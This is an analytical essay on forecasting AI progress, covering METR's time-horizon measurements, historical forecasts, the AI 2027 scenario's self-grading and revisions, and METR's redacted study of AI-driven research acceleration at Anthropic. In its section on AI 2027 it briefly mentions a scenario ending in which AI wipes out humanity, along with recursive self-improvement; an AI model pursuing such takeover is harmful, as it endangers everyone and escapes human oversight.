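Out-of-sample tests have also become less informative as models have improved. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to place an upper limit on its ability. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new task set as "nearly saturated" within weeks of its release. Only 5 of the set's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR had timed humans on 5 of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, and used estimates for the rest.

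The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Its lower end is no higher than the point estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, so the data are compatible with anything from no progress between the two models to a twelvefold jump. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in its fits in March 2026, and it now warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

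Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. METR pays testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a month-long task (160 hours) would cost at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers could take that much time away from their jobs. Such tasks are also hard to mark automatically, because people may disagree about whether someone did a month's work well.

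*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November 2026 revision of its test, which tries to address both problems by including much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving on tasks that software can check, but they were weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its researchers found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America quotes no growth rate for these tasks, and a first round of results is not enough to calculate one. Until METR has tested several generations of models on them, the evidence for extending the trend line will come mainly from tasks whose answers a program can check.

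## How past forecasts of AI turned out

METR has only been able to test its trend line since 2025, but people have been forecasting AI since the 1950s. The most famous failed forecasts come from the early years, and they are weak evidence against extending trends because the forecasters had no measured trend to extend.

In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. He and Allen Newell published the predictions in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They had already written a program that proved theorems in logic, and they judged that computers would soon solve harder problems. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that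 within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. This prediction was also based on judgement, and by 1985 it was plainly wrong.

The mathematician James Lighthill made the opposite case in *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973), a report for Britain's Science Research Council. He found that AI had not had the impact its researchers had promised, and he blamed the "combinatorial explosion", the way possibilities multiply as a problem grows. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking ahead ten moves means considering 35¹⁰, or nearly 3 million billion, sequences. British funding for AI fell sharply after the report. Lighthill was right about the programs of his day, but he also relied on judgement, and he didn't foresee how much further ahead programs would be able to search with faster computers and better ways of discarding bad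 moves.

### Input trends that broke

Forecasters have also gone badly wrong when relying on measured trends. In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, which charted the compute used in the largest training runs from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program. It had grown 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Amodei and Hernandez expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would end soon.

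Later models fell far below that trend. A doubling time of 3.4 months means that the compute used in the largest training run grows more than 11-fold a year. At that rate, it would have grown nearly 600-fold between AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and GPT-3 in May 2020. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. By the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, the trend's projection was more than 4,000 times too high.

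Training compute kept growing exponentially, but more slowly than forecast. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) covered many more models than OpenAI had and found a doubling time of about six months since 2010. OpenAI's trend line was based on few models, and its last and highest point was AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than almost any other model of its time. An error of less than a factor of two in the doubling time made the forecast badly wrong within three years.

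Growth in parameter counts led to a cruder mistake. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, 117 times as many. In 2021 the head of the chipmaker Cerebras told Wired that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion, roughly 570 times as many as GPT-3. The number spread widely on social media in a picture of a tiny circle beside an enormous one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed it before the release. OpenAI never published the true figure, but the most widely repeated outside estimate is 1.8 trillion, which would make the rumour about 55 times too high. Meanwhile, DeepMind's Chinchilla had shown developers that they could get better results by using compute to train on more text instead of adding so many parameters.

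GPT-4 took about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3, and another 70-fold increase would have put GPT-5 at about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Instead, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, and even GPT-6 Astra falls short of that figure. GPT-5 still did better than GPT-4.5 on most tests, because OpenAI had put more of its effort into later stages of training. Developers increase whichever input gives them the most improvement for their money, so the trend in one input can break while the systems keep improving.

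### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts of test results have often erred in the other direction. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for a contest with prizes for accurately forecasting the best scores on four tests each June for the next four years. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compares the crowd's first-year forecasts with the actual scores.

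The largest error was on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best score was about 7% at the start, and the crowd expected 12.7% by June 2022. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the crowd expected 57.1% and the best model got 67.5%. Progress was slightly faster than forecast on a video test and slower than forecast on an image test, which measured how well classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them. The crowd therefore greatly underestimated progress in language models, but not in AI as a whole.

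Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote AI 2027, was among those surprised. In July 2022, as he recalls in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), he admitted that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on both language tests. He moved his median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from 2060 to about 2050.

In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran a larger exercise called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and the rest were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. They forecast alone and then in teams, where they tried to persuade each other.

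*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored the tournament's short-term forecasts. On four AI questions, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The median superforecaster predicted that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert predicted 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' skill at forecasting elections and wars had not carried over to AI, and the experts' knowledge of the field helped only somewhat.

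The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month, along with members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

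The expert median corresponds to a doubling about every seven months, which is METR's long-run rate. The panel had in effect extended the slower trend, although METR had already published evidence of a faster one. The panel's forecast for December had nearly come true by May. The year isn't over, but a best score can only go up, so the forecast could still prove correct or too low, but not much too high.

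### Surveys with moving dates

Surveys of when AI will match people in everything are harder to score because the event hasn't happened, so we can only see whether the respondents change their minds. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences nearly the same questions. Katja Grace and colleagues reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Each date below is the year by which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of AI matching people in everything.

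| Survey | Respondents | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Machines can automate every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date researchers forecast for tasks hardly changed in the six years to the 2022 survey, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys. The researchers were probably reacting to a striking product, because if they had been steadily extending a trend, their dates would have moved in smaller steps as the data came in.

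The gap between the last two columns is even harder to explain. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation. Yet in 2023 the researchers put these events 69 years apart. Since a change of wording can move the answer that much, 2047 is not a reliable measure of expert knowledge.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median of 2050, but it used a different definition, under which AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The difference between 2047 and 2050 therefore doesn't show that experts became more sceptical. On a question about how important AI will be by 2040, which the institute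 repeated word for word, the panel's expectations rose over nine months, and the superforecasters' rose most.

### How AI 2027 made its forecast

The most detailed test of a fast forecast is AI 2027, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. In it, the fictional company OpenBrain automates programming in early 2027, uses its AI systems to speed up AI research, and has superintelligence by the end of that year. In one ending, AI wipes out humanity.

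Part of the scenario's credibility came from Kokotajlo's earlier record. In 2021 he wrote a story called *What 2026 Looks Like*, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* claims that "he got it all right" before listing exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not in 2024 as he had predicted. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected did not appear. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, helped to write AI 2027, so the blog's assessment isn't independent.

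AI 2027's central date was the arrival of a "superhuman coder", which its *Timelines Forecast* defines as a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The forecasters estimated this date in two ways. In one, they extended the trend in METR's time horizon until it reached the length they thought such a system would need. In the other, they forecast when AI systems would reach the top score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then added time for each remaining gap between the test and real work.

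The first method wasn't a plain extension of a straight line. It gave considerable weight to growth faster than exponential, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, all the later ones together take a finite time:

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 40 months

The horizon then becomes infinite within three and a half years, however short it was at the start. The forecasters argued that a system able to do very long tasks would have the general skills to do even longer ones. That may be true, but METR's data could not establish it, and this assumption made the result much less sensitive to METR's measurements. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* responds to the criticism that the group relies too much on straight lines by calling a straight line a great place for a forecast to start. Critics could as easily have objected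 that the forecast departed from the straight line too soon.

*Comments on AI 2027* objects to the second method on historical grounds. It argues that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they keep finding new gaps after AI has closed the old ones. A reply there maintains that earlier tests were more obviously far from what superhuman coding needs, but concedes a resemblance to the old belief that a machine would need general intelligence to master chess.

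The scenario was also faster than its authors' median forecasts by the time it was published. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. One author, in a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027*, put the scenario at roughly the 80th percentile of aggressiveness, meaning he had seen about an 80% chance of slower progress. Readers nevertheless associated the forecast with 2027 because of the scenario's title.

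### The authors' grades

An early outside check was favourable. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the predictions for August 2025, which it called the easiest to verify, had come true by the end of September, about a month late. That delay is not trivial, since taking six months to make five months of predicted progress implies about 83% of the forecast pace.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. For each quantitative prediction, it compared how long reality took to reach a value with how long the scenario had allowed. If something took ten months instead of six, progress was at 60% of the forecast pace. It concluded that quantitative progress overall was at about 65% of the forecast pace and that most qualitative predictions were on track.

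AI 2027 was too optimistic about some measures of progress and too cautious about others. It expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October, rather than by June as forecast. The forecasters guessed that no company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, though they stressed how uncertain this was.

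The score depended heavily on how they combined the grades. Averaging across categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while averaging across the 15 individual predictions gave 75% (mean) or 84% (median). They preferred the category averages, even though this lowered their score, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which they considered less informative than measures of ability.

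The forecast for the 80% time horizon could be graded a success or a failure, depending on whether the data were compared with the model or with the curve originally shared with the public. The time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027. But it had grown at only 0.66 times the pace of the public curve, which was too steep because of an error.

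According to a critical essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, the 65% hid the most important failure. AI 2027 depends on AI speeding up its own development, and Kokotajlo and his coauthors had scored progress on that measure at only 17%. Kokotajlo replied that they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up AI development in April 2025, and that the growth had been about as fast as they expected but from a lower starting point. That fairly explains the 17%, but it means the forecast was built on a wrong estimate of the present, for a quantity that nobody can observe directly.

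In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its grade to between 70% and 90%, partly because it was grading a different set of predictions. It had dropped the mid-2025 test scores, including the large miss on SWE-bench, and the compute predictions for late 2025. Dropping expired predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but the new figure isn't a fair score for the original forecast. The group said the biggest miss was public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey it had chosen. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened.

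### Revisions in both directions

The forecasters have published their changing predictions for when AGI will arrive. They define AGI as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The 2018 figure is reconstructed from an old forecast, and the April 2026 figures are derived from their statement that both dates had moved about a year and a half closer.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
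|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The later dates given in January 2026 followed a new model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point. Newspapers reported a retreat. The Independent wrote in *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* that the forecast for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the 2030s. The AI Futures Project complained that this and similar articles compared the single most likely year in the old forecast with a different statistic from the new model, and that they attributed Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo.

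The distinction matters because these forecasts have a long tail of late dates, which puts the median later than the most likely year. A forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year and still think AGI will probably come later. But the authors admit that they hadn't displayed their old medians prominently, and the newspapers were right about the direction in which the forecasts had moved. Kokotajlo's median had moved by more than two years and Lifland's by about four.

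Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed course and moved Kokotajlo's date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system so capable that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. New models had kept to METR's fast trend, and Kokotajlo now assumed that time horizons double every four months instead of every five and a half. He also cut the 80% time horizon that he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

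That cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months, so a good part of the change came from the shorter requirement. Even so, going from 1.5 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 10.4 doublings. At a constant four months per doubling, that would take until late 2029, so Kokotajlo's earlier date required growth to speed up.

A forecaster at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, was also surprised, as he describes in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Opus 4.5 and its OpenAI rival performed well above his expectations, and then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again. Two surprises in the same direction suggested to him that he had been wrong about the pace of progress and not just about one model.

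The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold, which would put it five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. This means a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

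Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up of that size by November below 4%. To update the model, they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. This is reasonable if the model is sound and an unlikely outcome occurred. If the model is wrong, the remaining simulations may be a poor guide, and the forecasters could not establish why it had failed. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Also requiring the simulations to match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026 moved the model's date later.

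Sympathetic readers disagreed about how much to change their minds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the direction was right, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case, and he asked why they had needed METR's report to believe what the companies were already telling them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that, even within that community, most people still thought the extreme dangers were a few years away rather than a few months. It also noted that Anthropic had redacted METR's most important evidence.

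Naam rejects the forecast on different grounds. Using company data on everyday research work, he calculates that AI 2027's original scenario overstates the length of tasks AI systems can complete by more than 100-fold. Some of this gap may come from the error in the authors' first chart, and they had warned that real work would lag behind tests. But the gap is almost seven doublings, and Naam's figures show it widening. AI's ability to speed up its own progress was the scenario's worst grade in early 2026, but by November it was the authors' main reason for expecting events to run ahead of the scenario. Both the low grade and the later high one were estimates of something outsiders could not measure.

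### What a track record can show

*AI 2027* has an advantage over most forecasts because it gave specific numbers in advance. Without such a list, people choose the examples afterwards. Sceptics remember Simon's chess prediction and supporters remember *What 2026 Looks Like*, but nobody has counted the forgotten scenarios from either period. It is easy to list one year's failures, as *2025 in AI predictions* shows. It includes a forecast that an OpenAI model would probably solve one of mathematics' million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in 2025, which it marks as false, and Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any single human, which it marks as mostly false. But bold individuals on social media are a poor sample of people who extend trends.

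Even a written list of forecasts contains less evidence than its length suggests. Reasoning models improved scores in mathematics, science and programming together, so a forecaster who did not foresee them would have been wrong on many questions for one reason. Test designers also prefer tasks that current systems fail but might soon manage, so forecasts about such tests are a poor guide to progress on work that nobody has turned into a test.

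Forecasters generally underestimated AI's test scores in the early contests, but not in 2025. Respondents to a survey at the start of that year expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by its end, but it reached only 81%, according to the AI Futures Project. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also describes forecasters as overshooting, though it advises them as a group not to change their views much because of it. These results don't fit the common view that forecasters expect too little of AI on tests and too much of it in society. After years of surprises, forecasters may have learned to expect large jumps.

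Some predicted effects of AI have not arrived on time. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI became good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists. The propaganda in Kokotajlo's 2021 story, and the public attention and Chinese mobilisation in AI 2027, also did not appear when predicted. These forecasts depended on changes in institutions or public opinion as well as in technology.

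Revenue is a large exception. Respondents to the same 2025 survey underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. The Second Thoughts essayist, replying to comments in 2026, called revenue extraordinarily high for such a young technology but extraordinarily low for systems as capable as their test scores imply. Forecasters can thus underestimate how fast customers will pay for AI while overestimating how much it will change their work.

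A good short-term record also gives limited support to a long-term forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on its short-term questions and how worried they were about human extinction, so accuracy could not settle their disagreement about that risk. A reader of Second Thoughts made a similar point about AI 2027. He described it as two stories, one in which progress continues much as before until early 2027 and another in which AI suddenly takes over most office work. Being right about the first would not confirm the second. Lifland expects useful evidence to appear before AI takes over that work, but thinks it will need to be interpreted carefully.

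Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but its definition was too vague for the prediction to be scored. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* supplied its own definition and gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have described what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically possible. If governments or companies slow development and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecast will not have been tested.

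## Evidence from inside AI companies and who can check it

*AI 2027* moved its forecast dates in November 2026 because of a single study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't find this out by testing a company's products. According to The Indian Express, three of the models METR based its estimate on were still unreleased, and Anthropic had finished training the first of them in July.

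### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data METR received included test scores for unreleased models, training compute, the efficiency of training methods, headcount, lines of code, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys about how much AI helps, according to METR's list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

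METR worked entirely from records and conversations. The consultant Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting data and doing analysis for the project. METR kept control of its conclusions, but it would have had trouble spotting an error in scores it could not reproduce.

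The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by a roughly constant number of points a year, so "twice as fast" means twice as many points a year. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explains that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's because Anthropic includes internal tests as well as public ones.

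METR estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also considered evidence it could not publish, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report some disagreement within METR's team.

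### How firm is the doubling?

The 95% interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed. Other assumptions gave values from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and METR said that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

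The result also depends on where the new trend begins. Anthropic had published its own estimates in the spring, when it announced Mythos Preview. In these estimates, progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the faster trend started with Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it started with Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview. The second estimate is so high because it is based almost entirely on one large jump.

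| Data and assumptions | Speed-up | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's spring data, new trend from Opus 4.5 | 1.86 | Forecasting AI Futures |
| Anthropic's spring data, new trend from Opus 4.6 | 4.28 | Forecasting AI Futures |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 | METR |
| METR, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 | Brinsa |
| METR, models from all developers included | 1.4 | Bot Mutiny |

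By October, several more models were above the old trend, which makes it less likely that the jump in the spring was a fluke. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had reasonably raised that possibility, and also suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging behind or might have used an unusually large amount of training compute for one model. The estimated speed-up also rose. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR attributed its own higher figure to the newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

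The catching-up explanation is still plausible. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers' models fits this explanation, but METR said the gap could also exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to tests than its competitors' models.

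METR also warned that the index might exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. The evidence as a whole makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely, but the factor of two is a best guess.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is a subjective judgement. METR could confidently rule out one alternative explanation, that Anthropic had begun to increase its training compute faster than before. It thought that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since.

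One researcher said in the interviews that programming a single idea used to take a day or two, so people skipped some experiments, but that with AI's help they now tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it was due to AI. From what METR heard at Anthropic, AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that it would soon do more by itself.

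Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own productivity. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. When it ran its own survey in the spring, METR (2026) had warned that people find complex quantitative questions like these hard to answer accurately.

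Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, the company's overall speed-up could be much smaller. Suppose half of a project's time goes to work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half to waiting for training runs to finish. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54%, of its former time, a speed-up of 1.85. If AI did the first half instantly, the speed-up would still be only 2.

An earlier claim by Anthropic, that Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive, drew a similar objection. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means the company would be just as well off without AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The author considered this equivalence very unlikely.

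Code is easier to count but also hard to interpret. *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's engineers were each contributing eight times as many lines of code a day as in earlier years, and added that this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) found that every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had at least doubled researchers' output. Colleagues at METR disagreed, and the only check on his mathematics came from Claude, Anthropic's own model. The assumption about conciseness matters a great deal, because if AI systems use four times as many lines for the same job, an engineer who contributes eight times as much code is doing only twice as much work.

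The 1.7-fold speed-up that *AI 2027*'s forecasters credited to AI alone follows from METR's estimates of the total speed-up (2) and AI's share of it (80%). The formula, 2^0.8 = 1.74, treats AI and the other causes as factors that multiply together. If the total speed-up is 1.3 or 3 instead of 2, the formula gives 1.23 or 2.4, without allowing for uncertainty about the 80%. A 1.23-fold speed-up would be a modest improvement in research tools, while a 2.4-fold speed-up would be a major change in how fast the technology develops.

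The economists Imas and Garicano instead attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. A company that hires more researchers and runs more experiments should make faster progress even without AI's help. METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this, because companies also spend money on staff, experiments and data.

However, this argument requires the growth rate of spending to have risen, not just to be high. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown about 4.3-fold a year on average since 2023. If each doubling of spending adds a fixed number of points to the index, steady growth at that rate would raise scores by the same amount each year.

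The two explanations also overlap. When Anthropic pays for more computers to run Claude for its researchers, an economist can count that as higher spending and METR can count it as help from AI. The difference matters for forecasts because spending has to stop growing this fast at some point, while help from better AI could keep increasing. Separating them would require figures on how Anthropic divides its computing power, which the public doesn't have.

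### What Anthropic removed

Under the terms of the study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, the company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

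Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR is worried about. The argument is coherent, since a method that doubles the pace at one company might do the same at another. But a company could make the same argument about almost any trade secret, and outsiders can't tell how many of these redactions it applies to.

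METR concluded that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. The missing evidence may therefore not strengthen the case for acceleration, though Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it does.

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new methods would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, so forecasters can't check the part of the study most relevant to whether the pace of progress will last.

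Earlier work by METR had not needed redactions on this scale. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. METR stated that, apart from omissions noted in the report, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. But that study had a different subject and probably required fewer details about how companies improve their models.

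Access to private documents did produce one finding that readers could not have reached alone. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, its regular assessment of the dangers from its own models, in which it stated that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below a factor of two, and the company wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

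METR concluded that the public version of Anthropic's Risk Report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*), so anyone who relied on it in August would have thought progress was slower than it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

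McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling more dangerous models. This analysis could fill some of the gaps left by the redactions, though it would come from the same company that made the redactions.

### Real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

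METR's study measures how fast Anthropic's models are improving, mainly on tests. Naam instead uses how often AI agents succeed at real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. He calculates that the agents have an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. For Mythos Preview, he reads 4 hours off METR's chart, which is 15 times the OpenAI figure and 27 times the Google one.

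At one doubling every four months, gaps of that size would put real work 16 to 19 months behind tests. Naam argues that the gaps are growing. If so, people who extend the trend in test results are forecasting something that matters less and less for actual research.

The agents look more capable when the threshold is 50% success instead of 80%. If OpenAI's estimate of 46% success on two-to-four-hour tasks and Naam's 80% horizon of 16 minutes describe the same agents, a logistic curve through both points gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. The two horizons differ this much because success falls slowly as these tasks get longer.

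Anthropic has reported much better results on its own work. According to Tom's Hardware, it said that Claude succeeded on 76% of the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A score for hard tasks can't be converted into a time horizon without knowing how long those tasks take people. Still, the gap between 76% at one company and 46% at another is a reason not to treat either rate as the general state of AI.

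METR's results and Naam's can both be correct, because METR estimated a rate of improvement at Anthropic and Naam estimated a level of ability at two other companies. Agents that reliably do only 16 minutes of work could still be improving twice as fast as earlier agents did.

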